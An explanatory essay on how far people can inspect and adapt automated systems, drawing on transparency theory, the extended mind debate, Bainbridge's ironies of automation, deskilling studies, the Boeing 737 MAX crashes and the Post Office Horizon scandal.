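# Human-machine systems that users can inspect and make their own

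## What it means to make a tool one's own

A human-machine system is a person and a machine that carry out a task together, such as a pilot and an autopilot, a doctor and a diagnostic program, or a driver and a navigation app. The machine does part of the work, and the person usually takes the blame or the credit for the result. Engineers, philosophers and lawyers have asked what the machine's design must offer the person for this arrangement to be fair. Much of the discussion is about how far people can see what the machine is doing and adapt it to their own purposes.

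A driver is crossing an unfamiliar city with Google Maps. Can she tell how good the app is, can she change it, and is she responsible for where it takes her?

In *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini*, Daniel (2026) announced for Google that the app would start to show the tradeoffs between routes, such as a longer trip with less traffic or a faster one with a toll. Android Authority described the earlier frustration with the app, which offered other routes without making clear why they might be better. Knowing the tradeoffs helps the driver choose a route, but it doesn't help her judge whether the predicted times are accurate. For that, she has little beyond her memory of past trips. She can also pick a different route, but doing so doesn't change how the app ranks routes.

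Google answers the third question directly in its additional terms for Maps. It tells users to exercise their "independent judgement", to use the app at their own risk, and to regard themselves as responsible at all times for their conduct and its consequences. A contract can allocate legal risk, but whether it is fair to blame her depends partly on the first two questions, because she needs something on which to base an independent judgement.

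An operator, such as the driver, is the person who runs or relies on a system while it works. "User" is broader and includes people at home. Moral agency is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to bear fair responsibility for what one does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), Western philosophers have traditionally reserved moral agency for human beings, and most deny it to current computers if granting it would mean holding the machine responsible.

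Opaque automation performs a task without letting its operator see how it works, judge how well it works, or change it. One example is the software that judges in several US states have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A civil society organisation investigated one such program in 2016 and found that judges, who still decided the sentences, did not fully understand how the program arrived at its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary.

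### Seeing through a tool and seeing into it

Making a tool one's own can mean practising with it until one stops noticing it, or understanding it well enough to alter it. People easily confuse the two, partly because the word "transparent" is used for both.

The first sense is transparency-in-use, in which a user who has mastered a tool attends to the task instead of the tool. The idea comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies experience from the inside. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, traces it to Martin Heidegger's example of a carpenter who hammers without consciously recognizing the hammer, the nails or the bench. If the hammer breaks, the carpenter notices it again as an obstacle, or simply as a lump with a certain weight. Maurice Merleau-Ponty described a blind person's cane in a similar way, though the cane is used for perceiving rather than acting.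 A skilled user feels the pavement at the tip of the cane. Naeem points out in *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition* that a novice feels vibrations in the hand and has to infer that there is pavement.

Wheeler also describes experiments in which blind volunteers were fitted with a camera that drove an array of vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After a short period of adaptation, volunteers who controlled the camera or moved their own bodies could reliably judge the number, relative size and position of objects at a distance. They normally stopped feeling the vibrations. Some could switch their attention back to their skin with effort, but they stopped experiencing the objects while they did so. With this device, at least, attending to the tool and perceiving through it seem to interfere with each other.

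The second sense is reflective transparency, the degree to which a user can see into a system's workings, materials and effects. People who call for transparent AI usually want this. Either kind of transparency can exist without the other, as Wheeler notes. An engineer may perfectly understand a device that lies broken on the bench, where nobody can use it without noticing it. A user may also stop noticing a device while using it, yet be unable to understand its inner workings, which is roughly the driver's situation.

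Andrada, Clowes and Smart bring the two senses into one taxonomy in *Varieties of Transparency*. They divide reflective transparency into three kinds. Information transparency is disclosure about the system, such as its algorithm and data. There is no fixed list of what to disclose, since a driver and a regulator may need quite different facts to judge whether an app is trustworthy. With some machine learning methods, even the designers are unsure how the system produced a given output. Material transparency covers the system's hardware, energy and labour. It is a separate category because a company could publish its whole algorithm and still leave its users ignorant of how much electricity a search uses, or who mined the metals in the phone.

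Transformational transparency, the least obvious of the three, concerns what regular use does to the user. Navigation is the standard example, and some evidence supports it. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers on virtual navigation tasks. Drivers with more lifetime GPS experience had worse spatial memory when they had to find their own way. Three years later the researchers retested 13 of them and again saw an effect of GPS use, this time over those three years. The results are suggestive, but 13 people is very few, and comparing drivers at a single moment can't show whether GPS weakened their memory or people with a weak sense of space rely on it more. Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, still found little research on how GPS use relates to unaided navigation.

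Tools can also change people for the better. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, describes someone who walks a city with a map until she has learned it and no longer needs the paper. The driver could be changing for better or worse, and nothing on her screen would show her which. Andrada and colleagues call this ignorance transformational opacity.

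Following Heersmink, Andrada and colleagues divide transparency-in-use into two parts. Procedural transparency is how fluently a person can operate the device, and representational transparency is how easily she can interpret what it displays. (Heersmink calls the second "informational transparency"; Andrada and colleagues renamed it to avoid confusion with information transparency.) A device can have more of one than the other. For example, a driver may read the highlighted route on a navigation screen at a glance but still fumble for the button that mutes the voice. Both kinds depend on the person as much as on the device. Nearly anyone can read a weathervane, but the banded pattern from a protein test means little to anyone except a molecular biologist.

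Reflective transparency also depends on the person. An ideal mind with unlimited time might be able to inspect a system that none of its actual users can. Andrada and colleagues argue that inspection in practice matters for ethics, rather than inspection in principle, which seems right. So a designer can't settle whether a system is transparent without saying to whom.

### Acting, and reshaping how one acts

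How much of each kind should a system have? Andrada and colleagues answer by way of a distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Basic agency is the capacity to act. Strong agency is the capacity to reflect on what one does, evaluate it, regulate it and organise it into projects over time. With a tool, basic agency means being able to perform with it, and strong agency means being able to think about one's relationship with it and rebuild that relationship. They don't insist that the line between the two is a real one, and suspect that the two are more intertwined than the labels imply. It is useful all the same, because the two kinds of transparency serve them differently. In condensed form, the table of Andrada and colleagues runs:

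| | Basic agency | Strong agency |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency-in-use | Necessary for acting fluidly through a tool | Can form a basis for regulating technology, but sometimes interferes with reflective use |
| Reflective transparency | Can inhibit action if there is too much of it, or the wrong sort, or at the wrong time | Necessary for deliberating about algorithmic systems and reshaping one's dealings with them |

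The lower left cell is surprising because it implies that a system can be too open. A driver on a fast road needs some opacity from her navigation system so that she can keep her attention on the traffic. Andrada and colleagues think that a system that obtrusively alerted her to every change of route or road condition would probably be very dangerous.

When the driver plans her route the night before, she might want to know why the algorithm prefers the ring road or how well it has been performing, or she might want to change how it allocates routes because she hates merging. Distraction is harmless then, so the same app can stay out of the way during the drive and be open to inspection during planning. Andrada and colleagues doubt that a technology can be highly transparent in both ways at once, though they offer no measurements. Their doubt matters much less if the driver needs the two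 kinds of transparency at different times.

Other systems fall elsewhere on the grid. Facebook's Edgerank algorithm, which selected the posts people saw, was so smooth in use that it was practically invisible, but its users could barely see how it worked or customise it. Some industrial decision-support systems are probably clumsy to operate but make it fairly easy to see how they reach a recommendation. A system that is both clumsy and hard to inspect may still be useful, though its operators will struggle when it goes wrong.

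Google's 2026 redesign of Maps helps a good deal with driving. Daniel describes a wider view of the road ahead, buildings that turn transparent before a tricky turn, and spoken directions like those a friend in the passenger seat might give. The stated tradeoffs and a street-level preview of the destination help more with planning. The division between planning and driving has started to blur. Schenck (2026), in *Now even CarPlay users can talk to Gemini during Google Maps navigation*, reported in October that drivers using Apple's in-car system can ask Gemini, Google's AI model, for alternate routes mid-journey. Speech keeps their hands free, but they still have to think about the routes to compare them while driving.

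Diaz (2026), in *If you're planning a holiday trip, Google Maps wants to help*, reported in November that Ask Maps, the app's conversational feature, was gaining the ability to build day-by-day schedules for a whole trip. This is a problem for the kitchen-table solution, which assumed that the driver would look into the app while planning the trip herself. If the app gives her a finished schedule, the design has to provide another occasion for her to look.

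### Whether the tool is part of the mind

Some philosophers think that a well-mastered tool can become part of its user's thinking rather than just an aid to it. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking sometimes takes place partly outside the head. Their test, which later writers call the parity principle, is to imagine an external process happening inside the head. If we would then call it part of someone's thinking without hesitation, we should also call it that when it happens outside.

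Clark and Chalmers give the example of the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while imagining the rotation takes about 1,000. Players press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to position it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that pressing the button is part of the player's thinking.

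They then extend the argument from processes to beliefs. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything down in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They list four features that make the case convincing:

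- Otto rarely acts on such matters without consulting the notebook.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He accepts it automatically when he finds it.
- He consciously endorsed it at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They were unsure whether the last is necessary.

A driver who never sets off without her navigation app and follows each instruction without question has the first three features, but she lacks the fourth because she has never seen the route before. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail on several counts except for people who were unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Such reliance, skill and trust are no longer unusual. The third feature should make designers uneasy, though, since it means a tool qualifies as part of the mind partly because its owner has stopped questioning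 it. Wheeler worries about smart tools that disappear from their users' attention in this way.

The rival view is that cognition is embedded, or scaffolded. Thinking depends heavily on notebooks and apps, but it happens in the person, and the tools only support it. Heersmink regards the choice between the two as too crude, and proposes to measure how tightly person and tool fit together along eight dimensions, all matters of degree:

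- the direction and density of the information flow between them
- how reliably the person can get access to the tool
- how durable the relationship is
- how far she trusts the information
- procedural transparency
- informational transparency, in Heersmink's sense of ease of interpretation
- individualisation, or how far the tool has come to fit this particular user
- transformation, meaning the changes that use brings about in the brain, in skills and in the tool

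A system that is high on all of Heersmink's dimensions is clearly extended, and one that is low on all of them is clearly embedded, with a wide range of unclear cases in between. Heersmink declines to rank the dimensions or set a threshold. In *AI Extenders*, Hernandez-Orallo and Vold (2019) place AI tools on a similar continuum, from loosely coupled external systems to processes that the brain has taken over completely, making the tool redundant.

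The navigation app rates higher on some dimensions of this scheme than on others. Information flows only one way from a paper map to its reader, but it flows both ways with the app, since the driver enters a destination and each missed turn alters the next instruction. Access is good as long as the battery lasts. Trust is mostly implicit, because so many other people rely on the same directions. Individualisation is harder to judge. Heersmink's examples are largely things that owners do to their tools, such as underlining passages in a book or choosing the programs on a tablet. Ask Maps instead draws on the places a person has searched for or saved, and in Daniel's example it finds restaurants with vegan options for a user whose request didn't mention them. The tool fits her better than before, but she didn't adapt it herself, so it is doubtful whether it is any more her own.

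Another dispute is whether a tool has to disappear from experience to count as part of the mind. If it did, any feature that drew attention to the app's workings might seem to stop the app from counting. Smart, Andrada and Clowes, in *Phenomenal Transparency and the Extended Mind*, deny that disappearance is necessary. Naeem maintains that it is, but in a weaker sense than usual, which requires only that using the tool doesn't rely on attending to it. A scientist who watches her own brain activity on a monitor, for example, attends to her brain while she thinks with it. A tool can likewise be part of a person's mind even while she attends to it. On either account, a designer can let the driver inspect the app without making it any less a part of her thinking, provided that she doesn't have to study it in order to follow it.

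Heersmink (2016) argues in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality* that a tool does not share responsibility, even when it is part of someone's mind. Otto's notebook can have cognitive status while he uses it, but it has no agency because it has no intentions. Heersmink does count Otto and his notebook together as a single agent, because Otto uses information he recorded himself to carry out his own intentions. The philosopher Ronald Giere would credit the agency to the human alone, so a driver's app would not be responsible on either view.

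Andrada and colleagues leave the dispute over extended minds open, and a designer can do the same. Suppose the company behind the driver's app changes overnight how it ranks routes and tells nobody. Clark and Chalmers thought that interfering with a person's environment might, in some cases, have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If the app is part of the driver's mind, the silent change looks something like tampering with her memory. If the app only supports her thinking, the charge is less serious, namely that the company has altered a product she depends on and can't easily check. Either way, she needs to be able to notice the change and reverse it. Otherwise, it is hard to see how she could fairly be held responsible for the route.

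## What opaque automation does to the people who operate it

The operators of a refinery or an airliner can't easily stop it when the automation fails, and companies employ them partly to take over when that happens. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automation makes people worse at taking over.

Bainbridge argued that a designer who considers operators unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them whatever was too difficult to automate. Operators are then left mostly with watching the automatic system and taking control when it fails. She thought both tasks could be harder than the work that was automated.

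### Losing the skill to take over

An experienced operator can move a chemical process smoothly to a new temperature with very few adjustments, while a novice leaves it swinging around the target. The sense of how much to adjust, and when, fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice when taking over from the automation. Operators usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal.

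Operators' knowledge fades as well. People learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing what happens, and they recall best what they use often. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation wouldn't have. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Someone responding to a sudden failure doesn't have that time and must act on very little information.

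Doctors may lose skill in a similar way. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compares unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

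All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the result. But nobody assigned the periods at random, and the patients or the workload may have changed. A drop of six points in a few months also seems fast for a loss of skill. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to show them where to look, which would be easier to reverse.

Beginners face a different problem, since they may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, from January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of the AI company Anthropic asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person needs to supervise an AI that writes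 code. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Participants who handed over the whole job averaged below 40%, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. People chose their own approach, though, so the more curious participants may have learned more anyway. The experiment covered one short session with a chat assistant, so it can't show what years of work with AI agents would do to people.

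Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them time on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training, which is a problem for companies that automated to save on labour.

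### Watching a machine that seldom fails

Experiments on vigilance had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

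If a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people do, its operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and it isn't clear on what basis, if human judgement was inadequate in the first place. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes the same irony in some medical AI, where the experts whose errors the software is meant to overcome end up overseeing it.

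In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed experiments on how people monitor automated systems in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than one should. It appears mainly when operators have other work competing for their attention, as most do. Automation bias means accepting a system's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads people to miss problems that the system doesn't report and to follow bad advice even when better evidence is in front of them. Parasuraman and Manzey found both tendencies in experts as well as novices, and neither simple practice nor instructions removed them. They explained both largely by attention. Busy people look away from a reliable machine because their effort seems more useful elsewhere, not because they are lazy.

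Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and describe the evidence on human oversight as mixed. But reliability makes oversight harder, because the operator of a system that fails once a year has almost no reason to check it on any particular day.

Automation can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it. In 1985 an engine on a China Airlines 747 lost power over the Pacific. The autopilot kept the wings roughly level for a while, which masked how hard the aircraft was pulling to one side. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the plane rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. Bainbridge had warned two years earlier that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault until it is out of hand, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

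Automation can also surprise its operators when nothing is broken. *Automation Surprises*, a 1997 chapter by Nadine Sarter, David Woods and Charles Billings, describes airline crews who discovered that the automation was doing something they hadn't expected. Modern flight systems have many modes, and the same input can have different effects in different modes. On the early Airbus A320, for example, a pilot set the descent with one knob, and "3.3" could mean an angle of 3.3 degrees or a much steeper descent of 3,300 feet per minute. Investigators thought that a mix-up of this kind might explain a crash near Strasbourg in 1992.

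Some systems also change mode by themselves. According to Sarter and Woods, this can surprise operators only if the machine can act without a new command, the operator's understanding of it is incomplete, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing. More flying practice would not complete the operator's understanding or improve the feedback.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, traces both crashes to software that most of the aircraft's pilots didn't know existed.

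The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two disagreed didn't work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

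Boeing expected pilots to cope if MCAS misfired. Federal guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and was not required to.

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, worked out the problem and told them to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported the warnings he had seen but did not mention the switches.

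The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft with the same sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew faced many other alerts, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea after 13 minutes with 189 people aboard. The two flights are close to a controlled comparison, and the obvious difference is that the first crew had an extra person who was free to think about the problem.

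Boeing told airlines about MCAS that November. On 10 March 2019, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopian investigators found that this crew had used the cutout switches, but couldn't then move the stabiliser by hand and turned the power back on. Disclosure came late, and it wasn't enough by itself because the pilots also needed a way to act on what they knew.

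The pilots don't fit Bainbridge's account of faded skill very well. Both captains had flown 737s for over 5,000 hours, and the Lion Air first officer for over 4,200, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. The journalist William Langewiesche argued in 2019 that better airmen would have saved both planes. The rescue on 28 October gives his view some support, but the two pilots on duty needed help to diagnose the fault. Daniel Carey, then president of the union for American Airlines pilots, told the committee that it was "presumptuous and not supported by fact" to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the crashes.

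### The Post Office Horizon affair

Britain's postmasters, who run local post offices under contract, had years to work out why their accounts were wrong, far longer than the minutes the pilots had, but most still couldn't. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in all its branches. Bugs in Horizon sometimes made it show more money than a branch held, although none was missing. The Post Office made postmasters pay for these apparent shortfalls and prosecuted many for theft or false accounting.

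At the end of each trading period, a postmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals, which Horizon compared with its own record. If the cash was less than £150 short, the postmaster had to make up the difference. If the shortfall was larger, the postmaster could choose to pay at once or over time. Horizon was deliberately designed without a button for disputing the figure. A postmaster could ring a helpline, but Horizon kept no record of the dispute. Without a completed statement the branch couldn't trade in the next period, so postmasters signed off figures they believed were wrong.

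They had little information to help them find the cause. Horizon gave them transaction logs for 42 days, later 60, which they could print on long strips of till roll. Fujitsu held a full record of every keystroke, but it charged the Post Office for requests above a yearly quota. The Post Office usually relied on summary data instead. In 2012 that data indicated that the postmaster at Lepton, in Yorkshire, had reversed a customer's £76.09 phone bill payment. He denied it and hired a forensic accountant, which few people would do over £76. A Fujitsu engineer then consulted the full record and found that the postmaster was right.

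Fujitsu's staff could also remotely insert transactions into a branch's accounts and make them look like the postmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and from then until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users signed in and out.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its findings in July 2025. It found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon launched that it could produce false data, and that a number of Post Office employees knew or should have known. The Post Office still maintained what the inquiry calls the "fiction" that the data was always accurate.

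The inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. Many of the accused probably pleaded guilty to false accounting on their lawyers' advice, because a conviction for theft would more likely have sent them to prison. About 10,000 people were eligible for redress in mid-2025. Families attribute 13 suicides to the affair. The inquiry could not establish the cause of these deaths, but it considers a link a real possibility.

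The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's findings are still incomplete. *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) announced in July that the other five volumes would be published together and were "some months away". In mid-November the Inquiry still listed only the first as published. The remaining volumes are due to include the detailed evidence on who knew what. Postmasters still use a version of Horizon. In 2019 experts considered it much more robust than earlier versions, but according to the first volume, later evidence may not fully support that view.

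Unlike the operators in Bainbridge's account, Horizon's had not grown complacent. Many noticed the errors at once and complained for years, but they lacked access to the records and any standing to contest them. Training and vigilance could not have given them either.

### The moral crumple zone

After such failures, the nearest human often takes the blame, which protects the automated system and the organisation behind it. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this role after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009 ice blocked the plane's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while flying it by hand. Elish argued that public accounts focused much more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation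 that had left them out of practice and confused.

The criticism of the Lion Air and Ethiopian pilots follows this pattern. Horizon fits the idea less well, because a crumple zone presupposes a crash, and in many branches no money had gone missing. The software produced both the apparent crime and the evidence against the suspect.

The concept doesn't settle who deserves blame, because operators sometimes behave badly. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Investigators found that a television show had been streaming on the driver's phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber. But Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge thought people couldn't do for long.

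Sterz and colleagues offer a better test than proximity. To oversee a system effectively, they propose, a person needs the power to change what happens, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. They regard the first three as sufficient for moral responsibility. Self-control includes the ability to keep paying attention, which they say may be missing if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The Uber driver is a mixed case by this test, because the job was dull but streaming a show goes beyond letting one's mind wander. The Lion Air crew lacked knowledge, and the postmasters lacked both knowledge and power. Psychologists have studied experimentally whether operators feel responsible, which is a separate question.

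### When a good record is enough

People can still have good reason to use systems they can't see into. One example is software that highlights growths during colonoscopy. Cesare Hassan and colleagues combined 21 randomised trials in 2023 and found that doctors detected adenomas in 44% of patients when they used such software and 36% when they didn't. A patient might reasonably prefer the doctor with the software, even if neither of them can say how it recognises a growth.

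The philosopher Alex John London defends this attitude in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, from 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and medicine has often gone wrong by trusting a plausible mechanism over a careful trial. London concludes that accuracy which people have tested can matter more than an explanation. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a more general case in *Grounds for Trust*, in 2018, which concerns computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow step by step. They hold that a person may justifiably believe the output of a reliable process without such insight. They name four sources of evidence for reliability:

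- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and matches the world
- tests of whether its results survive changes in assumptions
- a history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

The last item means that somebody still needs to understand a good deal, even if the user doesn't.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue, mainly from military examples, that people of good character and well-trained judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know a minimum about what the systems do. In one example, a program flags a man as a threat, but a human reviewer watches the video and sees that he is unarmed. The reviewer's judgement works here because the video is evidence independent of the program's verdict. A postmaster with excellent judgement had no such evidence. Judgement also needs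 practice, which automation tends to remove.

A system's proven record can justify trusting it only if the record comes from the task it will be used for. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had treated them as emergencies and given them intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger.

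A system's average reliability is also a poor guide to an unusual case. Suppose, with invented figures, that an accounting system creates a false shortfall in one branch statement out of every 10,000, and that theft causes a real one equally often. The system is right about 99.99% of the time, but half of the unexplained shortfalls an investigator sees will be false (leaving aside honest mistakes). When postmasters sued, the Post Office's expert reasoned from Horizon's overall reliability to the individual branch, which makes it easy to overlook how many unexplained shortfalls could be false. High reliability may justify using a system for routine accounts, but it can't justify convicting someone on its output alone.

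Finally, the people who rely on a system need access to its record. London can point to published trials, and Durán and Formanek have in mind scientists who can test a simulation or ask colleagues who have. Postmasters learned about Horizon's reliability from the Post Office, which was demanding the money and itself depended on Fujitsu to diagnose faults. Branch complaints were part of the system's real record, but Fujitsu kept no full count of the bugs they revealed.

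## Noticing that a familiar tool has gone wrong

A tool with a good record can still develop a fault, or meet a situation that nobody tested, after its user has come to depend on it and has usually stopped paying it much attention. Some philosophers propose designing smart tools so that users can't stop noticing them. Others argue that a person can safely rely on a tool without thinking about it, as long as a failure would make her think about it again.

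### The case against invisible tools

In *The reappearing tool*, Wheeler argues that smart tools should remain noticeable to their users. He starts from the fact that skilled users stop noticing their tools, an effect that interface designers have often treated as a goal. He quotes the philosopher Alva Noë, who thinks a doorknob may be badly designed if people notice it at all.

Wheeler sees no reason why software that does part of a person's thinking couldn't disappear from notice in the same way. One of his examples is a "cognitive assistant" that James Kozloski of IBM patented. The device would track its owner's activities, learn their patterns and predict what information she needs. She would probably notice an assistant that talked to her. If it projected information into her field of view instead, she might act on it without noticing where it came from.

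Such software may also sort the world differently from its users. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues altered pictures of cars so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. A neural network that had learned to recognize pictures of cars classified the altered ones as not showing cars. Developers can add pictures like these to the training data, but Wheeler compares this to flattening a lump under a carpet, which tends to come up somewhere else.

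Someone who no longer notices her assistant will catch some of its odd classifications before they do any harm, but subtler ones could influence her for a long time, for instance by slightly changing how she classifies other people.

Wheeler then turns to the extended mind, the idea that a tool can be part of someone's mind. If a tool must first disappear from the user's attention, an invisible assistant already meets one condition. Its classifications could then become the user's own unconscious beliefs, and other people could presumably judge her for them as they would for any other belief. Wheeler concludes that designers should avoid making such tools disappear from attention, though he accepts this in simpler tools.

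This last step is the weakest. Smart and colleagues, who deny that a tool must disappear to be part of the mind, think the argument reverses cause and effect. When a pen breaks in the middle of a long multiplication, the writer notices it, but it stops being part of the calculation because it is broken, not because she noticed it. If they are right, a tool can stay in view and still be part of the user's mind. The practical worry remains, though, because a driver who follows a wrong instruction ends up in the wrong place whether or not the app's error counts as her own belief.

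### Between invisible and intrusive

A tool can also be too visible. The architect Usman Haque wanted people to hold "conversations" with intelligent buildings, comparing their own idea of a space with the building's. Wheeler doubts that people normally want to argue with their technology. He would prefer something between a tool that goes unnoticed and one that people must argue with, and he illustrates this with the difference between music and Muzak, the bland recordings that companies piped into workplaces to keep productivity steady. Workers heard Muzak without listening to it, whereas music invites people to listen. His everyday examples are road signs and the spoken directions of a map app, which drivers notice and can question without having to stop driving.

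Wheeler concedes in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines* that it is hard to give up invisible tools altogether. Leon Reicherts and Yvonne Rogers studied a conversational assistant that prompted newcomers to data analysis about which kind of chart to choose. They concluded that such prompting suits unfamiliar or open-ended problems, while an ordinary graphical interface suits people who know what they are looking for. So unobtrusive tools seem to work best on familiar tasks, where users are also least likely to question them.

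His answer is to design smart machines to work like signs. Suppose a driver is looking for Edinburgh Castle and a sign points right. She takes in the sign and turns without interrupting her driving. But if she had thought the castle was on the left, she could notice the conflict and think about it.

The closest thing to a test is a 2013 study by Vaiva Kalnikaitė and colleagues of a device that clips onto a supermarket trolley and scans barcodes. A row of lights shows how far a product has travelled, the colour of the lights shows whether it is organic, and a small face shows how the shopper's choices compare with other people's. Shoppers found the device intuitive and said it didn't disturb their shopping, although it slowed them down. They checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy.

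Wheeler takes the slowing down as a sign that the device left room for critical assessment. But the shoppers were reconsidering their groceries, not the device, and these results don't suggest that they would have noticed a false reading. He also imagines a trolley whose neural network colours foods by healthiness and sometimes gets them wrong, so the shopper goes home with unhealthy snacks. A visible tool gives its user an opportunity to check it, but more noticeable colours wouldn't help this shopper much unless she knew something about the food.

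### Relying on a tool without watching it

Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, take Wheeler's worry seriously but reject his remedy. They imagine EarSpeak, a wearable device that recognises objects and names them through an earpiece. Saira, who is blind, has used it for a year. She no longer notices the voice, and is simply aware that there is a door in front of her. (It is uncertain whether people can take in speech without attending to it, so a device that communicated by touch might be a safer example.)

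Naeem and Hauser point out that users seldom stop noticing a really bad tool. Another user, Amna, has an early version of EarSpeak that says nothing about doors. She keeps walking into them, has to watch out whenever the device is silent, and sends it back. If she couldn't return it, she might learn to trust EarSpeak when it spoke and to draw no conclusion from its silence. In time she could do this without effort. Her way of using the device would then be reliable, which is what matters to Naeem and Hauser, even though the device itself wasn't.

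A rare fault is harder to deal with. Suppose Saira's EarSpeak begins to miss one table in every hundred. She can see no pattern in the misses, so she has no rule to protect her. But one day she is standing in her own kitchen, where she knows there is a table, and EarSpeak is silent. The silence seems wrong to her, and she becomes aware of the device again. Similarly, a person who glimpses a lion in a dark city street doubts her eyes, which she had been using without thinking about them.

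Naeem and Hauser call this epistemic integration. A person has epistemically integrated a way of forming beliefs if it is reliable and she could notice if it stopped being reliable. They contrast this with metaphysical integration, in which a tool becomes part of someone's thinking whether or not she could tell that it was failing. Wheeler fears metaphysical integration without epistemic integration.

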